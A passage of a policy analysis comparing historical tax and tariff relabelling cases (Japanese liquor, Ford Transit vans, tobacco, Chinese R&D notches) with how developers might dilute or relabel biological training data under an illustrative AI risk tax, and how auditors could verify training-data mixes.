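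Evidence about what buyers would switch to mattered much more here than in the British food cases. A central question was whether people used the drinks for the same purposes and would switch between them as prices changed. This is close to Weisbach's test for where to draw a tax line.

Japan raised the tax on shochu and cut the tax on whisky, and both are now taxed at about ¥10 a litre for each degree of alcohol, according to *ビール・発泡酒の酒税に関する要望書* (2025), a petition from the Japanese brewers' association (ビール酒造組合). The brewers calculate their figures from the legal rates and use the comparison to ask for a tax cut, because beer is taxed at ¥31 on the same measure and canned chu-hi at ¥20. The petition also includes a survey in which 17.8% of people who mainly drank happoshu or third-category beer at home said they would drink less if six cans cost ¥50 more. The survey is weaker evidence than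 the tax figures because it relies on what people told a lobby group about future purchases.

In the European Union, a higher-taxed firm can argue that its competitor's exemption is state aid, meaning an unfair advantage that a government gives to selected businesses. Finland taxed sweets and ice cream from 2011 but left out biscuits and other close substitutes. After a complaint to the European Commission, the Finnish government abolished the tax from the start of 2017, before any court had ruled on it, citing the risk that it broke state-aid rules.

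Judging from taxes on food and drink, a domain-based AI risk tax could face a similar challenge. Under the illustrative schedule, a company that spent $10 million training a protein model would owe three times as much as one that spent $100 million on a general model, even if biologists could use either model for the same work. The first company could cite their shared customers as evidence of unequal treatment.

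The government's best answer would be that the protein model is more dangerous. EU state-aid law could accept that answer because it compares firms in light of the tax's purpose. Under the WTO's rules on goods, protecting health is a defence only as an exception with its own conditions, and a model sold as an online service might fall under different rules. In either case, the government would need evidence that the two models differ in risk, which would be harder to show if the general model had learned a lot of biology.

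## Changing the declared identity or use of a product

Japanese brewers had to change the drink itself to get a lower rate. Importers can sometimes get one with little or no change to the product, by persuading customs officials that it is a different kind of product or by declaring a different use for it. Court records describe these methods in detail, but sales figures and company accounts are better evidence of how much relabelling goes on.

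### How customs officials classify goods

The World Customs Organization maintains the Harmonized System, a list of more than 5,000 groups of goods, each with a six-digit code. Nearly every country bases its tariff on this list and adds its own digits for finer distinctions. The first four digits identify a heading, such as 8703 for passenger cars or 8704 for vehicles that carry goods, and the later digits identify subheadings.

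*Ford Motor Company v. United States* (Wallach, 2019) explains that officials choose a heading by applying the system's general rules of interpretation in order and stopping at the first one that gives an answer. They start with the wording of the headings and the legal notes attached to them. If a product fits two headings, they choose the more specific one. For a mixture or a set, they go by the part that gives it its essential character. If that fails, they take whichever heading comes last in the list. British VAT law has no such tie-breaker for cakes and biscuits.

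Most headings name a thing, so the duty depends on what the product is. American law also has headings based on principal use, where the duty depends on what buyers mostly do with goods of that kind, regardless of what a particular importer plans for a shipment. Under a heading based on actual use, the importer has to show what happened to the particular goods. With this kind of end-use rate, two identical machines can be charged different duties because only one of them went to a farm. Sometimes a name also implies a use, as with "wood screw", which in the tariff means a metal screw for fastening wood.

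Customs officials classify goods by their condition on arrival. In 1912 the US Supreme Court applied this rule to pearls that arrived loose, so they were taxed less than a finished necklace would have been. The rule keeps duties uniform, because an officer at the port can see the goods but not the importer's plans for them. It also gives importers a reason to make goods look, on arrival, like something taxed less.

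### Dark sugar

In the 1870s the American duty on sugar depended on the sugar's colour, because lighter sugar was usually more refined. Officials compared each shipment with numbered samples from the Netherlands, kept in sealed bottles. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound on sugar no lighter than number 7, 2 cents on sugar up to number 10, and 2.25 cents on sugar up to number 13. A surcharge raised each rate by 25%.

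New manufacturing methods then made it possible to produce sugar both dark and pure. The Treasury suspected producers of darkening good sugar to save duty. It told customs officers to measure purity with a polariscope, an optical instrument, and to move dark sugar up a band if it tested too pure. In 1879 the collector at New York used this method on sugar darker than number 7 and charged the importers, S. & W. Welsh, at the two higher rates. They sued to get the difference back.

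The Supreme Court ruled for the importers in *Merritt v. Welsh*, in its 1881 term. Justice Bradley reasoned that Congress could have chosen a chemical test but had chosen colour. If colour had become a poor guide to quality, only Congress, not customs officers, could change the law. Producers already bleached sugar to help it sell, so they were also free to leave it dark, or even add molasses, to make it cheaper to import. Bradley saw no fraud in this "so long as no deception is practised" and customs officers could freely examine the goods.

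The courts never established that anyone had darkened this sugar on purpose. The collector offered evidence of extra lime and molasses in the boiling, but the trial judge excluded it, and the Supreme Court agreed that the evidence made no difference.

Bradley did not decide whether colouring sugar after manufacture would be fraud. Justice Matthews, dissenting, replied that if so, colour alone could not be the test, since an officer comparing samples cannot tell when the colour was added. Matthews identified a gap in the majority's reasoning, but his solution would have required officials to work out each sugar's "natural" colour. In 1883 Congress followed Bradley's suggestion and began taxing most raw sugar by polariscope, which left producers little to gain from darkening it.

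### Mutants and human beings

In 1993 and 1994, the toy company Toy Biz imported about 90 kinds of action figure from China, including characters from the X-Men and Spider-Man comics. The duty was 12% on dolls and 6.8% on toys that represented animals or other non-human creatures. Law and the Multiverse's *Are the X-Men Human?* (2011) quotes the wording that distinguished dolls, "representing only human beings". Toy Biz could argue for the lower duty without altering its figures, by claiming that they were not human.

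The case went through several rounds. Judge Ridgway dealt with some of the figures in 2001, and Barzilay (2003) gave the final decision in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, nearly ten years after the imports. Toy Biz won on the action figures but lost on a doll called Jumpsie. According to TariffLens, a company blog about tariffs, it also lost on at least one mutant, Silver Samurai, because the figure looked like a man in armour. If that account is right, the court classified the figure by its appearance rather than by the character's story in the comics.

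This was an honest classification dispute, like the one over Jaffa Cakes, because both sides could inspect the toys. But the company's position in court seemed at odds with the X-Men stories, in which mutants ask to be accepted as people. A seller can describe a product differently to its customers and to customs officials without lying to either if the legal category differs slightly from the everyday one.

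### Vans with temporary seats

Ford made two versions of its Transit Connect van in Turkey for the American market, a passenger van and a two-seat cargo van. The duty was 2.5% on passenger vehicles and 25% on cargo vehicles. The 25% rate dated from a 1960s dispute over European tariffs on American chicken. On a van worth $15,000 at the port, the difference was $3,375.

Ford shipped the cargo vans with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. Before the vans left the port, a contractor unbolted the seats, removed the seat belts and fixed a steel panel over the space for passengers' feet. On some vans, it also replaced the side windows with solid panels. Removing the seats took less than a minute. They had no headrests, their fabric was cheaper than that of the front seats, and Ford had not tested them on customers. Ford had hired the contractor to discard them all before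 customers had ordered the vans. Ford also considered taping some windows in place to make them easier to remove, but did not.

Customs ruled in 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles. The U.S. Court of International Trade disagreed in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), because the vans had working seats when they arrived and the seats' later removal was irrelevant. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2019. The passenger heading covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons", and the appeals court held that these words require a court to consider what the maker intended.

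The engine, chassis and side doors supported Ford's case, since the passenger version had the same ones. The rear interior counted against Ford because it had a bare metal floor and no air vents, speakers or side airbags. Ford's brochures advertised the vehicle as a cargo van, buyers received it as one, and Ford had found in its own market research that the vehicle had little appeal for personal use.

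Wallach insisted that this did not abandon the rule that goods are classified by their condition at import, because a maker's plans before shipping are part of what "designed" means. But the appeals court also relied on what happened to the vans after import. Ford asked the Supreme Court to review that point, and it declined in June 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. United States*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* that the ruling departed from settled principles of classification. The complaint has some merit, although the appeals court confined its approach to the few headings whose names imply a use.

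The sugar and van rulings are compatible because the laws used different tests. The sugar was dark on arrival, and the reason for its color was legally irrelevant. The vans did have seats, but their classification depended on what they were for, and the seats were poor evidence of that.

### Where tariff engineering ends

Tariff engineering means designing a product to meet the requirements for a lower duty. It is lawful in the United States, and Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) stresses that the Ford ruling did not change this. An importer has a strong legal position if the product really has the trait that qualifies it for the lower duty, keeps that trait after import, and is accurately described to customs. An importer in doubt can ask for a binding ruling before shipping.

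US law does, however, penalise false statements about goods that affect the duty, even when they are only careless, and it reserves the largest penalties for fraud. The government pursued Ford under this law after winning the classification case, and in March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M* alleges that Ford presented hundreds of thousands of vans with "sham rear seats" between 2009 and 2013. The settlement also covered allegations that Ford understated the value of some vans, which would be plain misdeclaration if true. The announcement does not give separate amounts for the seats and the undervaluation.

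Ford admitted no liability, according to Business Today (2024), and no court found any. The appeals court had also declined to decide the government's claim that the seats were a "disguise or artifice". It is therefore still unsettled whether Ford made a false declaration or just relied on a legal argument that one judge accepted but that ultimately lost.

The ruling might not cover every temporary disguise. The makers of Harberger's Chilean panel trucks really had designed them as trucks, so a court that considered the maker's purpose might have found nothing wrong.

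### Chips taxed by destination

The 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 chips passing through the United States to China is a current example of an end-use rate. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation of 14 January, applies the tariff to chips in two narrow bands of computing performance and memory speed. White & Case infers in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) that the bands are meant to cover the H200 and a similar chip from AMD. The tariff does not apply to chips more powerful than either band allows.

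Chips within the bands are exempt if they are for any of these uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs or replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres
- civil industrial equipment outside data centres
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary can add others. These cover most uses of such chips, so the tariff falls mainly on chips bound for China.

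An importer claims an exemption by putting the code for that use on the customs entry. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) lists a zero-rate code for each of the seven uses and mentions no certificate. The proclamation left the Commerce Secretary to decide whether to require one. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expected importers to need certificates and supporting documents, while White & Case noted that the instructions did not specify what proof would be enough. The customs broker A.N. Deringer created its own form, the *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), for its importer clients to sign.

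Older American end-use rates are stricter. An importer who claims the exemption for farm machinery, for example, has to keep and submit documents showing how the buyer used the machinery. Use is easier to check for a tractor than for a chip, which can do a different job every hour. A purpose declared by an AI provider would be hard to check for the same reason.

The definitions could let an importer try several codes without stating anything false. A "U.S. data center" must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, so a chip for a 60-megawatt site does not qualify under that code. But the site's owner may count as a startup, a term the proclamation borrows from a securities law that can cover companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. The owner could also claim research and development, which includes any systematic use of knowledge to produce useful services.

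The most valuable false declaration, that chips bound for China are for an American data centre, is also risky. Anyone who wants to sell the chips lawfully in China must apply for an export licence, and officials could compare the application with the earlier declaration. They would have no second record to check if a company claimed to be doing research but used the chips for something else in the same building.

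The duty these declarations save is hard to estimate. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers paid the tariff on hardly any of the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026, and attributes this to the data-centre exemption. That overstates the exemption's effect if, as seems likely, much of the equipment contained chips outside the two bands, on which no tariff would have been due whatever their use.

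The exemption may not last. The Commerce Secretary had to report on the data-centre market by 1 July, but no report had appeared by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). The exemption was still under review in October, when *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), by the technology companies' lobby group CCIA, asked the government to keep it and drop the 100-megawatt minimum. UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported in late November that the US had not yet announced rates for a broader chip tariff.

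A separate tariff plan announced that month largely exempts chips and servers as products, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. The importer therefore does not have to declare a use, and customs officers only have to decide whether the product is a server.

### Pipe tobacco and heavier cigars

Ford's contract with the port contractor became public through litigation, and trade statistics would not have shown it. Tobacco sales data give a better measure of how common relabelling is, because American manufacturers have to report how much of each taxed product they sell.

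In April 2009 Congress sharply raised the tax on loose tobacco for rolling cigarettes but raised the tax on pipe tobacco much less. The tax on both had been about $1.10 a pound. Afterwards, the tax on rolling tobacco was almost $22 a pound higher than the tax on pipe tobacco. The law distinguished the two partly by packaging and labelling, so a maker could often switch categories by printing a new label.

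The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced the results in a 2012 report, *Tobacco Taxes*.

| | Tax from April 2009 | Sales in January 2009 | Sales in September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling tobacco | $24.78 a pound | about 2 million pounds | 315,000 pounds |
| Pipe tobacco | $2.83 a pound | about 240,000 pounds | over 3 million pounds |
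| Small cigars | 5.03 cents each | about 430 million | about 60 million |
| Large cigars | 52.75% of the maker's price, up to 40.26 cents each | 411 million | over 1 billion |

Pipe tobacco sales rose more than twelvefold in under three years while sales of rolling tobacco collapsed, which suggests relabelling rather than a rise in pipe smoking. But relabelling cannot explain the whole increase, because combined sales of the two kinds rose by nearly half. The likely reason is that the tax on ordinary cigarettes had also gone up and some smokers had switched to rolling their own with cheap "pipe" tobacco.

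Reclassifying the cigars required a small physical change. A cigar counts as large if a thousand of them weigh more than three pounds, or about 1.36 grams each. Before 2009, the tax on a cigar that the maker sold for 6 cents was about 0.2 cents if it was small and 1.2 cents if it was large. The new rates raised these to 5 cents and 3.2 cents. Any cigar with a maker's price below about 9.5 cents became cheaper to sell as a large one, so manufacturers added a little weight. Fuel economy rules produced the same bunching in cars, except that cigar makers wanted to be above the threshold.

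GAO estimated that the two shifts had cost the government between $615 million and $1.1 billion by September 2011. A later GAO report put the cumulative loss at $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. The estimates are ranges because nobody knows how many smokers would have cut back if they had paid the higher tax. The sales figures also do not show how much of the change came from makers relabelling an old product and how much from smokers moving to a different one, or whether any particular label was unlawful.

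### Office costs reported as research

Company accounts can sometimes show whether a change is real or just relabelling. From 2008 China taxed the profits of approved high-technology firms at 15% instead of 25%. Among other conditions, a firm had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research if those sales were below 50 million yuan, 4% if they were between 50 million and 200 million, and 3% if they were higher. The research threshold created a notch because the lower rate applied to all of a firm's profit.

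A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 20 million and research spending of 7 million would need to raise its research spending to 9 million to qualify. If it moves 2 million of ordinary office costs into its research account, it saves 2 million in tax every year. Spending another 2 million on real research would use up most or all of that saving.

Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021) studied the scheme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using firms' tax records. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their size group, which showed that they were responding to the tax but not how. Chinese accounts list research as part of administrative expenses, so a firm that relabels office costs as research will report lower administrative expenses of other kinds. A firm that does more real research has no particular reason to cut those other expenses.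 Chen and colleagues found that they dropped abruptly, as a share of sales, at the thresholds.

The drop in other expenses is good evidence of relabelling, but it does not directly measure the total, because firms that choose to cross a threshold differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues built a model in which real research makes a firm more productive later and relabelled spending does not. They fitted it to the clustering, the drop in other expenses and firms' later productivity, and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research spending. That figure depends on the model, while the drop is visible in the firms' accounts.

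So roughly three-quarters of the reported spending was real, and the scheme increased research. Chen and colleagues also found that when relabelling is common, a threshold can encourage research more effectively than an ordinary tax credit. A credit pays a firm for every yuan it relabels, whereas a threshold gives it no reason to relabel more once it qualifies.

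## Relabelling training data

Under the Chinese scheme, a firm could cut its tax by moving office costs into its research account. A developer under the illustrative schedule would have a similar opportunity, because its rate would depend on how much of its training mix counted as biological sequence data, and only the developer would have a full record of that mix. The responses described here are inferences from arithmetic, a lapsed reporting rule and research on checking training data.

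### The 2023 executive order

The closest legal precedent is an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report to the US government on their most powerful models. The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, but only 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" (Federal Register, 2023). Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Secretary set permanent ones. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

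The order defined "floating-point operation", "omics" and "synthetic biology", but not "primarily" or "biological sequence data". Its reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data and containing at least tens of billions of parameters. A company could also have argued that the duty did not cover a small model trained only on DNA, although the stopgap thresholds covered "any model".

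The research group Epoch AI surveyed nearly a hundred biology models to see which ones the order would cover. Its paper, *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, takes "primarily" to mean a majority and points out a gap. The language model Galactica-120B used more than 10^23 operations, and its training data included protein and gene databases, but the lower threshold probably did not apply because most of the data was text.

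Epoch AI calculates that a larger general model, trained with 10^25 operations, could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences in its training data and still train mostly on other data. Developers typically train a model of that size on about ten trillion tokens. Assuming an average of 200 letters per sequence and one token per letter, the protein sequences would make up 14% of those tokens.

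The gap between the two thresholds was also wide enough to allow deliberate dilution. One protein model in the survey, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6 × 10^23 operations. Its developers could have doubled that by adding ordinary text and still been at about one-eightieth of the general threshold. Companies had little to gain from doing this because the order required a report, not a payment, but a 30% tax would give them a financial reason to do it.

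### What the law counts

The word "primarily" is about as vague as "made from the potato" was in the Pringles case. Even if everyone agrees that it means more than half, the law still has to specify the unit of measurement.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million training a model on a trillion letters of DNA. Each letter is one token for the model and one byte on disk. At the 30% rate, training and tax together cost $13 million. The developer could instead add English text, which has about four bytes per token, until DNA was just under half of the mix. Training cost rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the cost of adding text depends on how many tokens of it are needed.

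| What the law counts | Text needed | Extra training | Training plus tax at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 100% | $20.2 million |
| Bytes, with one DNA letter in each | 250 billion tokens | 25% | $12.6 million |
| Bytes, with four DNA letters in each | 62.5 billion tokens | 6.25% | $10.7 million |
| Documents | 0.5 billion tokens | 0.05% | $10.1 million |

Dilution saves money only if it adds less than about 29% to the cost of training, because $10 million × 1.287 × 1.01 comes to $13 million. The developer is much better off paying the tax if the law counts tokens, but saves about $375,000 by diluting if it counts bytes. In the second case, the government loses $2.875 million in tax and the developer spends $2.5 million on training it did not want.

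The third row of the table involves no change to the data. DNA has only four letters, so a file can store four of them in one byte. A developer that repacked its files this way would need only a quarter as much text. A byte rule would therefore have to specify how to store the data before measuring it.

The last row assumes that the DNA comes as a million records of a million letters each and that a web page has 500 tokens. A million short web pages would then match the DNA in number of records. Counting records could also greatly overstate the share of data from a protein database, which has an enormous number of very short records.

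Counting only unique data has a different weakness, because developers often train on the same data several times. If the trillion letters were 250 billion letters that the model read four times, the developer would need only 250 billion bytes of text, read once, to match them. That again takes 6.25% more training.

Counting tokens is safer, but only for models that are almost entirely biological. A model whose mix is 60% DNA by tokens needs only 20% more training, on other data, to bring that share down to half. At the illustrative rates, diluting the mix would be cheaper than declaring the model as biological for every model with between 50% and about 64% DNA. Models would therefore bunch at the 50% threshold, as Gillitzer and colleagues' model predicts.

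Developers can also make tokens cheaper. Researchers sometimes train a small version of a model and enlarge it later. If the developer trained on the text while the model was a tenth of its final size, a trillion tokens of text would add only about 10% to the cost, for a total of $11.1 million. Counting training compute instead of tokens would prevent this, because training on the text would take only a tenth as many operations as training on the DNA. The two measures give much the same result when a model stays the same size.

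Whether dilution saves money also depends on the tax rates. If the high rate were 25% instead of 30%, dilution by bytes would no longer save money in the basic example. Dilution by tokens would save money only if the high rate were above 102%. These figures assume that the added text neither helps nor harms the model. A developer that wanted its model to answer questions in English would get some value from the text and would dilute more readily.

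### Starting from a general model

A developer may not need to buy any extra text, because someone else may already have paid for it. Suppose the developer takes a free general model, trained on ten trillion tokens of text, and spends $10 million training it further on the trillion letters of DNA. If the law counts all the data the model has been trained on, DNA is 9% of the mix and the tax is $100,000. Epoch AI lists a small real example, a version of Meta's LLaMA that researchers fine-tuned on instructions about proteins.

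The obvious answer is to count only the data that the developer added, which in this case would be all DNA. The European Union takes this approach in its disclosure rules, which require developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company that becomes the provider of a modified model reports only the data it used for the modification and names the original model.

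As a tax rule, this would give developers another way to avoid the 30% rate. A developer could download a biology model, train it further on text, and owe 1% on that training. The tax would still work if the original developer had paid the 30%, but not if that developer was in a country without the tax. Most of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey are free to download.

The charge would also be small when the added training was cheap. Developers often leave a large model unchanged and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. If training the adapter cost $200,000, a 30% tax on that cost would be $60,000, even though the finished system would have all the abilities of the large model.

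### Splitting the training

Any threshold or allowance gives developers a reason to divide their training into stages. A run of 3 × 10^23 operations would have been well above the order's lower threshold. Four runs of 0.75 × 10^23, each continuing from the last, would all have been below it if the government had counted them separately. The data-tax proposal described earlier deals with this by charging for each increase in the running total of data used to train a model.

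A running total is harder to keep when several companies are involved. One company could train a model on text, a second could train it further on DNA, and a third could sell it. The third might truthfully say that it had never handled biological data. As with the rocket sold in two boxes, the customer gets the thing the law defines even though no single company sells it.

A developer could keep its sequences out of training and put them in a database that the model searches while answering a question. The EU's summary does not have to include data used this way unless the model also learns from it. This change might reduce the risk, because a model that looks up a sequence has not necessarily learned the patterns that would help it design a new one. The size of any reduction would depend on the task.

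### Data that fits more than one label

Protein data can also take different forms. The LLaMA variant learned from protein sequences embedded in English instructions, and a developer might declare that data as text. Protein databases also include hundreds of millions of three-dimensional structures predicted by AI. These structures are lists of atomic positions, which are not obviously "sequences", although they describe the same proteins.

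Synthetic data, which AI models generate, raises a similar question. Suppose a biology model produces billions of artificial sequences and a second model learns from them. No organism has those sequences, so the second model's developer could argue that they are not biological. The European Commission anticipated a similar problem and requires a developer that trains on another model's output to name that model or describe it, including its training data where this is necessary to prevent "circumvention".

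Chemistry and medicine overlap with biology even without such tricks. Chemists can write a short protein as a string of atoms and bonds, and a hospital's records may contain stretches of patients' DNA. A developer with a financial reason could label the protein as chemistry and the DNA as medicine, and neither label would be plainly false.

### Changes that reduce the danger

A developer can also change its training mix in ways that plausibly make the model less dangerous. In UniProtKB, a large protein database, about 97% of entries come from cellular organisms and 2% from viruses, only some of which cause disease. Suppose the developer in the example had a similar mix and left out every viral sequence. The model might be less able to help someone modify a virus, although anyone with a copy could train it further on the missing sequences.

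Under the illustrative schedule, this would cut the tax by only $60,000, because training would be 2% shorter but the mix would still be entirely biological, so the 30% rate would still apply. Dilution by bytes would cut the tax by nearly fifty times as much without removing any sequences. Britain's drinks levy avoided this problem because a maker could get below its threshold only by reducing the sugar in each litre.

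### How accurate data labels are now

Developers assemble training data from many sources, and the labels on those sources are unreliable even when no tax depends on them. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the origins of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. They concentrated on licences, which set out what others may do with the data.

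More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on GitHub and Hugging Face, the main websites for sharing them. Of the Hugging Face licences the team analysed, 66% belonged in a different category of use, often because the label was more permissive than the dataset's author had intended. The team reduced the share without a licence to 30% by tracing the datasets by hand. Licences are missing or wrong partly because people repeatedly combine and repackage datasets, and information gets lost each time.

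These errors concern licences, and subject labels could be more or less accurate. An auditor can check a licence label against what the dataset's author wrote, but often has nothing similar for checking a subject label, and one dataset can cover many subjects. To describe each dataset's contents, Mahari and colleagues had GPT-4 read a sample of 100 examples and name up to ten topics.

Missing labels may be a bigger problem for a tax than wrong ones. If unlabelled data counts as non-biological, a developer can lower its tax by leaving biological data unlabelled. If it counts as biological, honest developers with poor records will pay the high rate on ordinary text.

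### Public summaries in the EU

The EU's training-data summary is the closest thing to a compulsory declaration of what a model was trained on. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and it lists large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. But it does not have to give the exact mix, because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. For each type of content, such as text or images, the developer only picks one of three very broad size ranges. A tax office could not tell from these ranges whether DNA made up 40% or 60% of the training data.

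The EU's AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a developer used a particular work. The duty to publish applies only to general-purpose models, so the developer of a model trained purely on DNA might not have to publish anything.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish them had applied to new models since August 2025, but enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, and older models had until August 2027. A count from before enforcement is weak evidence of how developers would behave when facing a fine, and even weaker evidence of how they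 would respond to a tax.

### Estimating the mix from a tokenizer

An outsider can look for traces of the training data instead of relying on the developer's word. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is one place to find them. Developers often publish it, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

To build most tokenizers, a program starts with single bytes as tokens, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in sample data into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the data. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joined a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is common in code and rare in prose.

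Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a calculation. They take samples of each category of data and count how often each pair occurs. If αᵢ is the unknown share of category *i*, and cᵢ(x) is how often pair x occurs in it, then the pair m that the program merged at a given step must satisfy

Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p), for every other pair p

Suppose that, per thousand bytes, one pair occurs 8 times in English and twice in code, while another never occurs in English but occurs 10 times in code. If the program merged the second pair first, code must have been at least half of the data. Each merge gives more limits like this one on the shares. The samples never match the original data exactly, so the method chooses the shares that break the limits by the smallest total amount.

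Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixes of data. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points with five languages. It was about 1.3 points with five kinds of English data (web pages, books, academic papers, Wikipedia and code), because those kinds share most of their vocabulary. Accuracy also depended on how closely the samples used for the analysis matched the tokenizer's training data. With ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the researchers used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers built from web pages.

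Those errors would be small enough for most tax purposes. DNA might be easy to separate because it looks so unlike English, though the published tests did not include it. A larger problem is that a tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. Meta reported that about 82% of LLaMA's training data came from the web and 4.5% from books. The mix inferred from the tokenizer was 11% web and 23% books, and Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix. For Llama 3, Meta took the first 100,000 merges from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer.

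A developer trying to hide its biological data could do either of these things with almost no effort. In the worked example, it would not need to do either, because a model that processes DNA one letter at a time needs no merges for DNA.

### Estimating the mix from a model's output

The model's output is harder to separate from its training. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a simple way to use that output to estimate the mix of training data. A model generates 2,048 texts, each starting from one random token, and a second program sorts them by source. The proportions should roughly resemble those of the training data.

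*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by correcting for the sorting program's mistakes. Suppose the program labels 90% of DNA correctly but also labels 5% of text as DNA. If it labels 48% of a model's output as DNA, the true share b satisfies 0.9b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.48, so b is about 50.6%. The uncorrected figure would have put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

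They tested the method on eight open models whose developers had published the mix. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the published mix, where 100% is a perfect match.

| Categories | Models | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 broad sources | LLaMA (two sizes), OLMo, Amber | 79–95% |
| 17 narrower sources | Pythia (two sizes), GPT-Neo | 62–66% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% |

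In a separate test, closer to a tax office's problem, the researchers replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a small model's training data with toxic text. Their estimates of the toxic share were 7.9%, 12% and 22.7%. An error of two or three points would not matter for a model trained almost entirely on DNA. But a developer that dilutes its training data has reason to stop at 49.9%, where an error of that size would make the estimate useless.

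The method also requires a fixed list of categories and is less accurate when they overlap. When Luo and colleagues tried to distinguish a general web collection from a filtered version of it, the score for one LLaMA model fell from 95% to 42%. Later training to make a model helpful can also distort its output, and a developer could exploit this by training its model to produce DNA sequences only on request. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as an indirect way to get a rough profile of a closed model. A rough profile would be enough to choose which developers to audit, but not to calculate a tax bill.

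### Checking the training record

An auditor with access to the developer's own records can do much better. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to test whether those records are genuine. The developer hands over the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals. The auditor could repeat the entire training run, but that would cost as much as the original, so the protocol relies on cheaper checks:

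- **Order of the data.** The developer has to derive the model's random starting point and the order of its data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the saved copies.
- **Recent memory.** A model does unusually well on data it has just seen. The auditor tests each saved copy on about 1% of the data that the developer says came immediately before it.
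- **Repeated segments.** If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor runs it again and compares the results.

The first two checks cost about 1.3% as much as the original training, or $130,000 for the $10 million model. Any repeated segments cost extra. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud ran their main experiments on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

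A developer under the illustrative schedule might claim to have trained on text it never used, which would dilute its reported share of DNA data without the expense of training on more text. The memory test is good at catching this because the model shows no sign of having been trained on it. The developer might instead hide some of its DNA data, which the memory test cannot catch because the auditor doesn't know what to test for. Hidden data tends to make the model change more than it should between saved copies, and repeating that segment of training then exposes it. But Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments.

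Liu and Sharma (2026) address this weakness in *Training Witnesses*. Their software runs alongside training and keeps a signed record of every model update, including fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after each update. It repeats a random sample of about 1% of updates on the spot to check whether the declared data gives the recorded result. In tests on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, it reliably detected added and missing data.

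Random checks suit a tax based on percentages because a developer has to falsify a lot of data to change one. If each false update has a 1% chance of being checked, and every check detects the falsehood, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is 1 − 0.99^k. A developer that hid DNA in 500 out of 10,000 updates would have a 99.3% chance of being caught. Somebody trying to plant a few harmful examples would be much more likely to escape detection.

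However, the software slowed training by up to 19% in the main tests. If cost rose in proportion, the $10 million model would cost as much as $1.9 million more, which is nearly two-thirds of the tax at the high rate. The developer also has to run the software from the start, so it cannot help with models that already exist. The practical version relies on the assumption that the developer cannot alter a disguised program, and a developer with millions of dollars at stake would have a strong reason to try.

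### Keeping the data secret

Choi and colleagues' protocol requires a developer to show its data, code and model to the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it lets one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) sets out such a system. The developer first commits to a list of data sources and rules for which data is eligible, and then proves that each training step used eligible data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another system, ZkAudit, lets an auditor request the result of any calculation on the hidden data. In principle, the auditor could request the share of the data that is DNA.

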